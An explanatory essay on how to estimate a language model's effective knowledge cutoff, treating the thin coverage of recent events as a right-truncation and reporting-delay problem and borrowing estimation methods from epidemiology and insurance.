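# Estimating what a language model knows about recent events

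## What a knowledge cutoff is and why the months before it are thinly covered

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, gets nearly all its knowledge of the world from text that existed when its developer trained it. Its knowledge cutoff is the date when that knowledge ends, which developers publish with each model, usually as a month and a year. The model knows little or nothing about events after the cutoff. Its knowledge of the months just before the cutoff is also incomplete, because people go on writing about an event for months and years after it happens. A developer who collects text in June gets only the first part of what people will eventually write about April.

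Epidemiologists have the same problem with cases of illness that doctors report late, and insurers have it with late claims. Both use delay estimation, which works out how late reports tend to come, and nowcasting, which estimates the final count for a recent period from the incomplete count so far. It isn't clear how much of this carries over to language models, which have no document count to improve, only what they retained from training.

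### How a model learns from a fixed collection of text

A language model is first trained on a very large collection of text. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the size of that model's collection as more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Throughout the collection, the training program repeatedly has the model predict the next token, compares the prediction with the actual one, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the correct token more likely. The model is better at continuing "the capital of Australia is" if its weights hold that fact, and by the end of training they hold many facts. A shorter stage, called post-training, turns the model into a usable assistant and may add some newer text, after which the weights stop changing.

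Everything a model recalls from memory comes from its training text. If that text ends in June and mentions an election due in November, the model can recall that the election is scheduled and guess the winner, but it has no information about the result. A search tool can supply newer text when a user asks a question, but it doesn't change the model's weights, and the model often has to decide from memory whether to search. If it misjudges where its knowledge ends, it may not search when it needs to.

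People use the word "cutoff" for several different dates, which causes much confusion. The *snapshot date* is the day somebody collected a body of text. A training set normally combines many such bodies, each with its own snapshot date. The *training data cutoff* is the date the developer gives for the latest text used in training. The *reliable knowledge cutoff*, often earlier, is the date up to which the developer calls the model's knowledge extensive and dependable. The *effective cutoff* is the date up to which tests show that a model knows a given source or subject, whatever the developer states. A model can have different effective cutoffs for football results and tax law.

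### Documents that go missing without trace

Suppose a couple invite 100 people to a party and ask for replies. By Friday, 60 have replied. The couple don't know what the other 40 will say, but they can tell from the guest list who hasn't answered. Statisticians call this *right censoring*, which means that we know a case exists but don't yet know its outcome.

Now suppose they had pinned an open invitation to a noticeboard and asked anyone who was coming to drop a note in a box. By Friday the box holds 60 notes. Five more may come, or fifty, and the couple can't tell which from the notes they have. This is an example of *right truncation*, in which records are missing from the data without trace because they would have appeared after the day of counting.

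Recent events are thinly covered in a training set because many of the articles, court judgments and memoirs that will eventually mention them have not been written yet, and nothing in the training set shows how many are missing. The *reporting delay* is the time between an event and a document that mentions it, and the *delay distribution* is the share of an event's eventual documents that appear at each delay. Adding up those shares as far as the snapshot date gives the event's *completeness*, written F(a) for an event of age a. If N documents will eventually mention the event, a collector that caught everything available would have N × F(a) of them in the training set, but no collector catches everything.

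Suppose, using invented figures, that two events will each eventually be covered in 400 documents. One event is two years old on the snapshot date, and the collection holds 90% of its eventual documents, or 400 × 0.90 = 360. The other is three months old, and the collection holds 45%, or 400 × 0.45 = 180. The training set therefore has half as many documents about the recent event as about the older one, although both will eventually receive the same coverage.

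A recent event can even rank below a smaller, older one. An event from two years ago that will only ever reach 300 documents already has 270 in the collection, while the recent event has 180 of its eventual 400. Anybody who knew the two percentages could correct the counts by division, since 180 / 0.45 is 400. But the collection doesn't include the percentages. A set of 180 documents might be 45% of a large event or 90% of an event half as large, and you can't tell which from the count alone. Estimating the percentages from text that is itself truncated takes some care.

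The shortfall also does not shrink over time, because it depends on the event's age on the snapshot date rather than its age when somebody asks about it. A year later, nearly all of the 400 documents may exist, but the model has still learned from only 180.

Notice too that both events happened before the training data cutoff. By that date alone, the model "covers" both.

### What developers state

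Anthropic, the maker of Claude, comes closest to acknowledging the problem, because it publishes two dates for most of its models. In its October 2025 documentation, Anthropic explained that the training data cutoff marks the end of all the data, while the reliable cutoff is the date through which knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". For example, it trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on public information through July 2025 but called the model's knowledge most reliable only through January 2025. Anthropic therefore vouches less for what the model knows about the six months in between, although the training data included text from them.

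The gap between the reliable cutoff and the training data cutoff varies from model to model. Anthropic does not explain the gap, but the obvious explanation is that text about events keeps appearing long after they happen. If the reliable cutoff simply marked the point where completeness drops below a fixed level, and text about events built up at a similar pace from year to year, the gap should be about the same for every model. The figures below come from the October 2025 documentation, Anthropic's *Models overview* as of May 2026, and two later Anthropic product pages, *Claude Opus 5* and *Claude Fable 5.1*.

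| Model | Reliable knowledge cutoff | Training data cutoff | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | October 2024 | November 2024 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | January 2025 | March 2025 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | January 2025 | July 2025 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | July 2025 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | May 2025 | August 2025 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | August 2025 | January 2026 | 5 |
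| Claude Opus 4.7 | January 2026 | January 2026 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | May 2026 | May 2026 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | June 2026 | 0 |

The gaps of zero at the bottom are hard to reconcile with how text accumulates. If the newest text in Opus 4.7's training data dates from January 2026, text about an event in late January had only days to accumulate. Perhaps whole months are too coarse a unit, or perhaps Anthropic changed how it sets the reliable date. Anthropic has not published its method, so an outsider cannot tell whether a gap of zero means better coverage of the last months or a different use of the label.

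Another possibility is that the training set contains text from after the stated cutoff. Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). The official template for this summary asks for the latest date of data collection. For Opus 5, Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) gives July 2026 for some of the data and says that the cutoff dates vary across its many datasets. Anthropic's web crawler, the program that fetches pages, also ran until July, two months past the date in the table. If much of that late crawl went into the model, the training data includes some weeks of follow-up writing about the events of May, which makes it easier to defend calling May reliable.

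The latest reliable cutoff on Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a site with a summary report on each model, is likewise May 2026, for Opus 5. The Hub's edition of 2 October 2026 (Anthropic, 2026) gives January 2026 for Fable 5, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.7, and no cutoff for models newer than Opus 5. A more recent edition of Anthropic's *Models overview* lists June 2026 for Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. It refers readers to the Hub for both kinds of cutoff, but the Hub's October edition has neither for any of these four models.

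Anthropic has published conflicting cutoffs for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On the Hub, it describes the model as reliable to May 2025 and its public web data as also being from May 2025. Anthropic's *Models overview* of May 2026 lists August 2025 for reliable knowledge and January 2026 for training data. Its help article *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives August 2025 as the end of the training data, and Anthropic had not changed that date a month later. The three dates for the end of the training data span eight months. August 2025 appears as the reliable cutoff in one place and the training data cutoff in another, so somebody may have copied the wrong column.

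Anthropic has revised the stated cutoffs of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, although each model was a fixed release. In June 2025, Anthropic (2025) called both models reliable to March 2025. The Hub now lists March as their training data cutoff and January as their reliable cutoff.

OpenAI's product page for developers, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a single knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026 and does not define the term. OpenAI's EU summary for the same model reports a web crawl that ran to approximately May 2026 and some data collected as late as 6 August. These dates can all be correct because much of the data a developer collects late is not news. OpenAI's listed sources include text generated by its earlier models, users' conversations, and work samples it commissioned from professionals. A bookkeeping exercise from July 2026 need not mention anything that happened that month. The latest collection date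 is therefore only an upper limit on how recent a model's knowledge could be, and that knowledge probably ends earlier.

Google also gives one date, but it has started to qualify it. The model card (a short public data sheet) for Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) gives a cutoff of March 2026, with a warning that in some domains the model's knowledge may be limited to January 2025, 14 months earlier, which is the date for the Gemini 3 family as a whole. The card for Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, published two months before, gave March 2026 with no such warning. The newer card is the frankest of the published statements, because in it Google concedes that a model's knowledge may not stop on the same day for every subject. But Google does not name the domains, so finding out where the model's knowledge of a given subject stops takes measurement.

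### Three ways for recent knowledge to fail

When a model wrongly answers a question about recent events, the user cannot easily tell what caused the error, and the remedy depends on the cause.

Some events are missing from the training data entirely. If a bridge collapses a week after the last snapshot, no document in the training set mentions it, and correcting document counts for thin coverage cannot recover it. From memory, the model can only acknowledge that time has passed since its training and that there have been events missing from its training data.

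Sometimes the training set covers an event only thinly. If the bridge had collapsed two months before the snapshot, the training set would hold the first news reports but not the engineers' findings or the trial. The model might recall the collapse vaguely, get the death toll wrong, or treat a major disaster as a local mishap. Statistics for late reports are most useful in this situation, the 180-document case, because they estimate how much is still to be published.

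Sometimes a newer fact replaces an old one. Suppose a minister leaves office after six years, a month before the snapshot. The training set might contain 10,000 documents that name her as minister and 180 that name her successor. Correcting for late text raises the 180 to 400, but the old answer still leads by 25 to 1. More counting will not fix this, because the old documents were accurate when they were written. The model has to take into account which statement is later. If she leaves after the snapshot, the training set has no sign of the change, and the model may name her as minister with complete confidence.

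People write about an event over months or years, part of that text reaches a training set, and the model learns to recall part of what it is trained on. Testers then try to infer the model's cutoff from its behaviour, and the model has to estimate the current year and how confidently to describe the last months it knows. The methods of epidemiologists and insurers fit most naturally at the first step, where some text is written late, but it is less clear how much they help with the other steps.

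## How text about an event builds up and reaches a training set

A document about an event reaches a training set after two delays. The *reporting delay* is the time between the event and the writing of the document, which may happen the same afternoon or ten years later. It depends on how long people stay interested in the event, and a developer can't shorten it. The *collection delay* is the time it then takes for a crawler to find the document and for the document to pass the developer's filters. The developer largely controls this delay, since it can run its own crawler, run it more often, or buy articles from publishers.

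### How fast people stop writing about an event

Much of the research on fading attention counts readers. Igarashi, Okada and colleagues (2022), in *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point*, tracked daily views of English Wikipedia articles about earthquakes, deaths of notable people, air accidents, mass murders and terrorist attacks. They fitted this formula, where S(t) is the number of views t days after the peak, as a share of the peak:

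S(t) = C₁e^(−βt) + C₂t^(−α)

The first term is an exponential, which shrinks by the same fraction every day: a third, at the typical β of about 0.4. The second term is a power law, which shrinks by the same fraction each time the elapsed time doubles, so its decline slows. With α at 0.3, it loses a fifth between day 20 and day 40. The exponential is larger at first, and the power law overtakes it 10 to 11 days after the peak in all five categories. Views rise again near day 365, probably because of the anniversary, so Igarashi and colleagues ended the fit at day 300 to exclude that rise.

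The evidence for the switching point is weaker than its consistency suggests. A simpler formula fitted slightly better for deaths and mass murders, and the new formula fitted only slightly better for other events. The sample also excludes articles whose views peaked five or more days after the event, which removes events that build slowly. More importantly, page views measure how much people read, and people can read an article without adding any documents for a crawler to collect.

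*Postmortem memory of public figures in news and social media* (West, Leskovec and Potts, 2021) measured the share of each day's English-language news articles and Twitter posts that mentioned each of 2,362 public figures who died between 2009 and 2014. Mentions rose sharply on the day of death and the day after, fell steeply until about day 30, then stayed nearly flat apart from a small spike on the anniversary. For the median person, news mentions peaked at about 95 times their usual level.

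One formula for how often the media mention a person at time t after their death is a·t^(−b) + c, where the first term is a burst of mentions that fades and c is a constant rate. For news, b is 1.34, and the burst drops below the constant after 14 days. The constant is close to the rate at which the media mentioned the person before death.

From this curve we can work out a rough completeness. The two parts are equal on day 14, which makes a about 34 times c. Adding up the burst day by day, about 83% of the first year's total falls within the first 30 days. But if we count every article that mentions the person, including those that would have appeared anyway, only about 25% of the year's articles fall within that month, because the constant part keeps adding the same amount every day. (The formula leaves out the day of death itself, which would raise both figures somewhat.)

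So a month after a celebrity dies, the coverage can be 83% or 25% complete, depending on what counts as a document about the death. The burst matters more for teaching a model that an actor has died, since a later article about her films may not mention her death. The constant part also has no end, so counting an event's "eventual" documents requires choosing a date to stop.

Over longer periods, newspapers keep mentioning the past, but slowly less often. In *Studying How the Past is Remembered*, Au Yeung and Jatowt (2011) used software to find references to the years 1900 to 1989 in 2.4 million news articles, nearly all from 1990 to 2010. On average, references fell roughly exponentially with distance in time, and the curve had much the same shape in each five-year block of articles. But individual countries had sharp peaks, such as 1939 for Poland, 1949 for China and 1975, the year Franco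 died, for Spain. These counts are closer than page views to a distribution of the delays between an event and the text written about it, although they miss articles that discuss an event without giving a date and include almost nothing from the first year after an event.

Books would be a natural place to look for writing that takes longer to appear. The usual source is Google's collection of scanned books, but *Characterizing the Google Books Corpus* reports that technical words became much more frequent in the English collection through the 1980s, as it took in more scientific literature. A fall in mentions of some past year could therefore come from a change in what Google scanned.

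### Which events fill in quickly

A celebrity death is the clearest case of an event whose coverage is mostly complete within weeks, at least if we count only the initial burst. But West and colleagues sorted the curves of news mentions into four groups, and in one group, with 7% of the people, mentions stayed well above their pre-death level for the rest of the year.

Coverage of an election starts in a similar way. Thousands of articles name the winner within a day, and a web snapshot taken a month later should contain many of them. Lawsuits, studies of who voted for whom and memoirs by campaign staff take much longer to appear. I know of no good count of how text about elections builds up over time, but it seems safe to expect that training data collected soon after an election will cover the result much better than the reasons for it.

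Text about a scientific result accumulates over years, because other researchers have to do their own work before they can cite it. Igarashi and colleagues review earlier studies that also fitted a two-speed decay to citations of papers and patents, but on a scale of years instead of days.

Text about a law can build up even more slowly in some respects. Newspapers report the vote, but much of the writing appears only after the law takes effect and somebody has to comply with it or sue over it. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, but Blankvoort and colleagues could not assess the training-data summaries it requires until 2026, after companies had published some. Training data from the summer of 2024 could include the whole Act but no examples of these summaries.

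People keep writing about wars and disasters longer than about other events. In the articles Au Yeung and Jatowt studied, the war years still stood out half a century later. *From UNDRR Reports to Event Records (2026)* gives a more extreme example from documents on disaster risk. Of the event records with a date, 22.3% concerned disasters before 2000, although only 67 of the 6,426 documents with a known publication year came out before then. These documents use old disasters as case studies and probably cite the famous ones repeatedly, so the figure can't be used to estimate how long people keep writing about an ordinary flood.

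A later event can also set people writing about an earlier one. Au Yeung and Jatowt found a small peak for Hong Kong at 1918, the year of the Spanish flu, which they attributed to the flu outbreaks there in 2003. *Memory Remains* (García-Gavilanes, Mollgaard and colleagues, 2016) found a similar effect among Wikipedia readers. After the Germanwings crash of March 2015, more people looked up an American Airlines crash from 2001, although neither article linked to the other. Across the sample, the extra views of old crashes were about one and a half times the views of the new ones, and the effect weakened over some 45 years. Someone counting articles about the 2001 crash in 2002 could not have predicted when the next surge would come.

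### From a published page to a training set

Many open training sets start from Common Crawl, a public archive that releases a snapshot of 2 to 3 billion web addresses roughly every month. Its crawler keeps a list of known addresses and fetches some of them. Developers then extract the text, discard pages that are low quality or in the wrong language, remove duplicates, and decide how much of each source to use.

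A page can be online for a long time before a crawler collects it. Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, model the web as an urn from which the crawler draws a sample of pages each round. Between rounds, some pages disappear and new ones replace them. They call the rounds a page stays online without being drawn its hidden time.

As an invented example, suppose 10% of unfetched pages vanish each month and the crawler fetches 40% of the rest. Of 100 new pages, it has fetched 36 after one month, 55 after two and 66 after three. It eventually fetches 78, and the other 22 vanish first. Paris and colleagues point out that no later filter can recover a page the crawler never fetched.

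The two delays compound. For example, people might eventually write 100 documents about an event that happened three months before the snapshot: 60 in the first month, 15 in the second, 5 in the third and 20 later. On the snapshot date, 80 of them exist. The crawler has had three rounds to find the first month's documents but only one to find the third month's, so it has collected about 40 + 8 + 2 = 50. It would have 78 for an old event of the same size. The documents not yet written would account for a shortfall of only 20%, but the collection has 36% fewer documents than it would for the old event.

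Real websites vary far more than in this example. Paris and colleagues got a better fit by splitting the web into a core of sites that appear in every crawl and a shell of sites that come and go. Common Crawl also favours well-linked sites, which probably helps national newspapers and hurts new local news sites. Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, found almost no relation between how thoroughly Common Crawl covers a site and how many of its pages pass a quality filter. He estimates that each crawl he examined missed tens of millions of good pages even though the crawler had their addresses.

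Filtering removes much of the remaining text. For C4, a training set from 2019, the filters kept 365 million of 1.1 billion English pages, according to Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*. One rule discards any page with fewer than five sentences. This could remove a larger share of early reports than of later ones, since West and colleagues found that documents mentioning a public figure were unusually short for about a month after the person's death, but this is a guess. Filters do not necessarily favour old text in general. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) found that average quality scores barely changed from one crawl year to the next in two of the three large collections they studied.

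Finally, a developer may use a collection that someone else finished long ago. *EngGPT2 (2026)* describes a model released in 2026 whose web text in five European languages came from FineWeb-2, a collection that ends with the crawl of April 2024. That part of its training data therefore contains nothing published after that crawl.

### How old the text in open training sets is

Web pages rarely carry a reliable date of writing. Dodge and colleagues estimated the age of pages in C4, a dataset built from a single web crawl in April 2019, by checking when the Internet Archive first saved each address. In a sample of a million addresses, 92% of those with a date were first saved between 2011 and 2019, and a smaller share dated from the decade before.

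The archive held only about 65% of the addresses. Depending on the age of the rest, the true share from 2011 to 2019 could be between 60% and 95%. The archive also recorded some pages many months after they went up, which makes them look newer than they are. Because the share covers nine years, it can't be used to tell whether there were few pages from the last few months before April 2019.

*What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to more collections, using 10,000 documents from each collection that lacked reliable dates. Documents from the five years before September 2023 dominated two of them, RedPajama and OSCAR. Others had a larger share from the early 2010s and before. Collections of academic papers have reliable publication dates and include work from before the internet, but they are a poor guide to news.

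The "last modified" date that some web servers send with a page is often not the date its text was written, because the server assembles the page on request and stamps it with the current time. Thompson (2024) shows this in *Improved methodology for longitudinal Web analytics using Common Crawl*. In a sample from Common Crawl's archive of September 2023, more than 10 million pages had a date in 2023 and only 1.3 million had an earlier one, so most of the sample appeared to have been written that year. But 53% of the dates on pages from the two main crawl days matched the moment of crawling exactly, and 70% fell within three seconds of it.

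Newer collections are dated, but mostly by when each page was crawled. *TiC-LM (2025)* sorts 2.9 trillion tokens into 114 monthly batches by crawl date, from May 2013 to July 2024. FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, now runs to 2025, and *SciTBERT (2026)* also dates its text by crawl year, noting that the same document can appear in several crawls. A page from 2014 that was crawled again in 2024 therefore counts as text from 2024. It can also be in the collection many times, while a page from last month is there at most once.

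Changes in the crawler also show up in these profiles. In 2017, Common Crawl began adding pages within two links of the million most popular sites. Thomas and colleagues found that the number of distinct sites doubled in one collection and tripled in two others that year, though the web itself had not tripled. They had to leave out a newer version of one collection, Nemotron-CC, because it had no dates.

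### When the last months would not be thin

Thin coverage may matter less than the argument so far implies. News comes in bursts, and search engines find it quickly. *Carbon Dating The Web (2013)* proposed using the date of Google's crawl to estimate when a page was first published, because the gap was usually short. If a developer's crawler is equally fast, a snapshot taken three months after a celebrity's death will miss very little of the initial coverage.

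The amount of text also grows, which favors recent events, but it would have to grow fast to make up for their incomplete coverage. In the earlier example, completeness was 45% at three months and 90% at two years. Eventual coverage would have to double in 21 months, or grow by nearly 50% a year, for a typical recent event to catch up. According to Thompson's figures, Common Crawl's archives roughly doubled in bytes between 2019 and 2023, but the number of pages fetched in each rose by only 17%. The page count reflects the crawler's budget more than the size of the web, but it limits what a training set built on Common Crawl can contain.

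Some of the growth also comes from language models. Thomas and colleagues used a program that detects AI-written text and found a sharp rise in such text after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. This text may well mention recent events, but an article generated from the first reports of a bridge collapse can't include what engineers found later.

Developers can also add recent text on purpose, and they have good reason to. Thomas and colleagues trained a separate small model on each crawl year and tested it on the other years. The models did best on text from nearby years, and they predicted later text less well than earlier text. A company whose users will ask about next year would therefore want its newest text well represented.

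A training set can repeat documents. The Pile, a collection of training text, includes Wikipedia three times. Using the 180 documents about the recent event twice would give 360, as many as for the older event. But all 360 would date from the first three months after the event, and a second copy may improve the model's recall less than a new article would.

Collecting for longer works better because it brings in new writing. On West and colleagues' news curve, the two extra months of crawling for Opus 5 would capture about 89% of the first year's burst of coverage after a death. If Anthropic used those articles, the model's coverage of deaths in late May need not be thin. Two months would capture a much smaller share of the writing about a law passed that week, since the first court rulings on it might be years away.

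## Estimating how late text arrives when the latest text is missing

To judge how thinly a training set covers recent events, a developer needs the distribution of delays between events and the documents that mention them. Averaging the delays across all dated documents that mention a dated event gives too short an estimate, because the slower documents about recent events have not been written yet and quick ones make up too much of the sample. For example, a collection made at the end of June can include articles written years after an old event, but for an event in May it can only include articles written within two months.

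Suppose each month's events eventually get 100 documents, with 50 appearing in the same month, 30 a month later and 20 two months later. The mean delay is 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.7 months. At the end of March, somebody collects all existing documents about events since January.

| Month of the events | Written the same month | One month later | Two months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 50 | 30 | 20 |
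| February | 50 | 30 | not yet written |
| March | 50 | not yet written | not yet written |

The collection holds 230 documents, of which 60 have a delay of one month and 20 have a delay of two months. The average delay is (60 + 40) / 230 = 0.43 months, which is nearly 40% too short even though every date is correct.

### Correcting for the documents that could not be there

Let t be the date of an event, d the delay of a document about it, and T the snapshot date. The document can be in the collection only if t + d is no later than T, which means that d can be at most T − t, the age of the event. Let f(d) be the share of an event's eventual documents that have a delay of exactly d. F(T − t) is then the share with a delay of T − t or less, or in other words the event's completeness on the snapshot date. So if a document is in the collection at all, the probability that its delay is d is

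f(d) / F(T − t)

For February's events, T − t is one month and F(1) is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. The formula gives 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375 as the share of documents with a delay of one month, which matches the 30 out of 80 in the table. For March's events, the formula gives 0.5 / 0.5 = 1 for a delay of zero, because no other delay was possible. The 50 documents about March therefore don't affect the corrected estimate, but they count in the simple average as 50 delays of zero.

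In practice we have to estimate f. The standard way is to choose the f that maximizes the *likelihood*, which is the product of the formula's values for all the documents. The simple average comes from a version of the calculation that leaves out the division by F(T − t). Park, Akhmetzhanov and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating epidemiological delay distributions for infectious diseases*, derive the same formula for the time between two events in an illness, such as infection and first symptoms. The formula also works for documents because it only requires that a case enters the data when the later event happens, and a document enters the record when somebody writes it.

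The formula assumes that the collector has everything written by T. Because of the collection delay, text from the last weeks before T is scarcer than the formula implies. One remedy is to measure the delay up to the day a crawler first fetched the page, which combines the reporting and collection delays. Another is to move T back and discard everything written later. Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021) did this with British COVID-19 deaths in *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*. They had data up to 9 April 2020 but used only deaths up to 5 April, because about 80% of deaths reached the authorities within four days. With a slow crawler, moving T back far enough would discard much of the recent text that a developer wants to learn about.

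### Working back from the longest delay

We can also estimate F by counting, without assuming a shape for the delay distribution. This method uses the *reverse-time hazard*, g(d), which is the share of documents with a delay of exactly d among those with a delay of d or less. We estimate g(d) using only events old enough for a delay of d to be visible.

In the table, only January's events are old enough to have documents with a delay of two months. They have 100 documents, 20 of them with that delay, so g(2) = 20 / 100 = 0.2. January's and February's events are old enough to have documents with a delay of one month. Together they have 160 documents with a delay of one month or less, 60 of them with a delay of exactly one month, so g(1) = 60 / 160 = 0.375.

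If no delay is longer than two months, F(2) is 1. Removing the documents with a delay of two months leaves F(1) = 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and removing those with a delay of one month leaves F(0) = 0.8 × (1 − 0.375) = 0.5. These are the true values. In general, with D as the longest delay,

F(d) = (1 − g(d + 1)) × (1 − g(d + 2)) × … × (1 − g(D))

The calculation runs backwards because we can compute the reverse-time hazard from documents that already exist. An ordinary hazard is the share of documents appearing at delay d among those that have not appeared before then, so computing it requires the number of documents still to come, which nobody knows.

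Statisticians developed these methods largely for AIDS. In *Inference based on retrospective ascertainment*, Kalbfleisch and Lawless (1989) analysed records of people who had probably caught HIV from a blood transfusion. Patients entered the data only when they developed AIDS, and doctors then worked out when they had been infected. People with long incubation periods were missing, and nobody knew how many there were. Kalbfleisch and Lawless showed that simple estimates were possible without assuming a shape for the distribution of incubation periods, but only for some quantities.

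Lagakos, Barraj and DeGruttola (1988), in *Nonparametric analysis of truncated survival-data, with application to AIDS*, treated the transfusion problem by reversing time. Kalbfleisch and Lawless (1991), in *Regression models for right truncated data with applications to AIDS incubation times*, used reverse-time hazards to compare delays between groups. The ratio of counts used above appears in Lawless's 1994 paper on events that have occurred but not yet been reported, where he also used the estimated F to predict final totals. Höhle and an der Heiden (2014), in *Bayesian Nowcasting during the STEC O104:H4 Outbreak in Germany, 2011*, restate the ratio in modern notation. Seaman and colleagues trace the estimator to a method that Lynden-Bell published in 1971 for small samples of quasars.

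The method's weakness is that all its estimates depend on the oldest events. If January's events had happened to get 30 late documents instead of 20, g(2) would be 30 / 110 = 0.27, and the estimate of F(0) would fall from 0.50 to 0.45, although nothing about March had changed. Seaman and colleagues advise using a shorter maximum delay if few cases are old enough to show the longest delays. A large web collection probably has enough documents, but they may cover too few old events, and thousands of articles about one old trial show the delays for only that trial.

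### What it costs to ignore the missing delays

*Using statistics and mathematical modelling to understand infectious disease outbreaks* (Overton, Stage and colleagues, 2020) estimated the mean time from infection with COVID-19 to first symptoms, using data up to 20 January 2020 on 65 people who had travelled from Wuhan. The estimate was 3.49 days without the correction and 4.69 days with it. The corrected estimate was close to what later data showed. Repeating it with 162 cases up to 9 February gave 4.84 days, as did data on 52 people infected outside Wuhan.

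The correction raised the estimated mean incubation period by about a third, but it raised the estimated chance of an incubation period over 14 days more than twelvefold, from 0.06% to 0.75%. It also raised the estimated length of quarantine needed for 99% of cases to show symptoms from 10 days to 14. This would matter for text too, because the error in the estimated share of documents that take years to appear can be much larger than the error in the mean.

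Park and colleagues measured the bias in simulated epidemics, where they knew the true delays. They used mean delays of 3.6, 5.9 and 8.3 days, let infections grow or shrink by up to about 20% a day, and sampled 200 cases per simulation with a cutoff at day 30. Methods that ignored truncation underestimated the mean delay more as growth got faster and delays got longer. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports that the underestimate reached as much as 50%.

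That is close to a worst case, because infections growing at 20% a day double every three and a half days, so most cases are very recent. The Ebola epidemic in Sierra Leone from 2014 to 2016 grew more slowly. Park and colleagues found that truncation there shortened the average delay from symptoms to a test by at most about half a day, when the average rose to about seven days.

News events do not double every few days either. If a collection covers ten years of celebrity deaths, and most articles about each death appear within a month, only a small fraction of the deaths are recent enough to distort the average, so a developer could estimate the delay quite well without any correction. The latest deaths would still be thinly covered, and the developer would need F to know how thinly. The correction matters much more for court rulings, scientific citations and other text that arrives over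 years, because many events in the collection are too recent to show the longer delays.

### When the number of events grows or shrinks

So far we have started from an event and looked for the documents written about it later. We could also start from the documents. For example, we could take all the articles written in March, check when the events they mention took place, and average the delays between event and article. Truncation doesn't affect this sample, since every article written in March exists by the end of March. But the average depends on how many events there were in each earlier month.

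In the table, 50 of the documents written in March are about March, 30 are about February and 20 are about January. Their mean delay is 0.7 months, which is correct. Now suppose people write just as promptly but coverage doubles each month, so that January's events eventually get 100 documents, February's 200 and March's 400. Then 200 of the documents written in March are about March, 60 are about February and 20 are about January, and their mean delay is only 0.36 months. If coverage instead halves each month, from 400 to 200 to 100, and people still write as promptly, the counts are 50, 60 and 80, and the mean delay is 1.16 months.

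Epidemiologists call this *dynamical bias*. Delays look too short when an epidemic is growing, because recent infections are overrepresented among today's patients, and too long when it is shrinking. To correct for this, we divide each count by the eventual total for the month it refers to. In the doubling case, this recovers 200 / 400 = 0.5, 60 / 200 = 0.3 and 20 / 100 = 0.2.

Some evidence on how people write about the past has this problem. Au Yeung and Jatowt measured how often news articles mention past years, so their curves depend on both how long people keep writing about a year and how much happened in it. The peak at 1939 for Poland reflects the importance of that year, so it isn't evidence that articles about a year typically appear half a century later.

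Park and colleagues show that in an epidemic growing at a steady exponential rate, truncation and dynamical bias are two ways of describing the same distortion, so adjusting for both, as some early studies of COVID-19 did, corrects for it twice. In the doubling case, the reverse-time method already gives the right mean of 0.7 months. If we also adjusted for growth, by giving double weight to delays of one month and four times the weight to delays of two months, the mean would rise to 1.16 months. Charniga and colleagues recommend looking forward from the events and correcting only for truncation, because this does not require knowing how the number of events has changed.

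However, ignoring the number of events also wastes information. Seaman and colleagues found that in some of their scenarios, this lost as much information as discarding 42% of the sample. For text, outside sources may provide good counts of events. For example, an earthquake catalogue lists every large earthquake, whether or not anyone has written much about it yet. If recent earthquakes resemble older ones in number and size, a shortage of documents about them is evidence of delay.

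But if an assumption is wrong, the estimate can be worse than it would have been without the extra information. For the British deaths, assuming that infections grew by 0.14 a day gave a mean time from symptoms to death of 36 days. When Seaman and colleagues estimated the growth rate from the data instead, they got 0.11, and the mean fell to 19 days.

### Delays longer than the window

None of these methods can detect a delay longer than the period the collection covers. The worked example assumed that nobody writes about an event more than two months later. Suppose instead that each month's events get another 100 documents over the following years. The collection at the end of March would be the same, but March's events would be 25% complete instead of 50%.

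The formula has the same limitation. If every delay up to two months is half as common as we thought, f(d) and F(T − t) both halve, and their ratio doesn't change. For February's events, 0.15 / 0.40 is 0.375, the same as 0.30 / 0.80. Statisticians say the tail of the distribution is *not identifiable*, meaning that different tails fit the data equally well and collecting more data of the same kind won't show which is right. This is the main limit on using the method for text, because people may keep writing about an event for decades.

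We can estimate the tail by assuming that delays follow a standard mathematical curve and extending it, but the result depends heavily on the choice of curve. Seaman and colleagues applied this method to 304 people who had died of COVID-19 in Britain by 5 April 2020. The average time from symptoms to death in the sample was 7.1 days, and only 2% had survived beyond 30 days. After correction, the estimate of that share among everyone who would eventually die of the disease ranged from 21% to 88%, depending on the curve and the method. The two curves they used gave similar results for delays under 31 days, so a good fit to the delays inside the observation window is not evidence about longer ones.

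A smooth curve could also miss a second wave of late cases. Seaman and colleagues give the example of very ill patients kept alive on ventilators for a long time. For text, the second wave might be articles about a trial three years after a bridge collapse. Nobody could predict those articles from how fast the first news reports declined.

Older events are a better source for the tail. If a news archive covers 20 years, we can use its articles about events in the first few years to measure how much people write a decade later. This assumes that people will write about this year's events at the same pace as they did about events 20 years ago, which is doubtful because the web has changed so much. Delays can change quickly even within one epidemic. In Sierra Leone, Park and colleagues found that reporting delays varied over time by far more than the bias from truncation.

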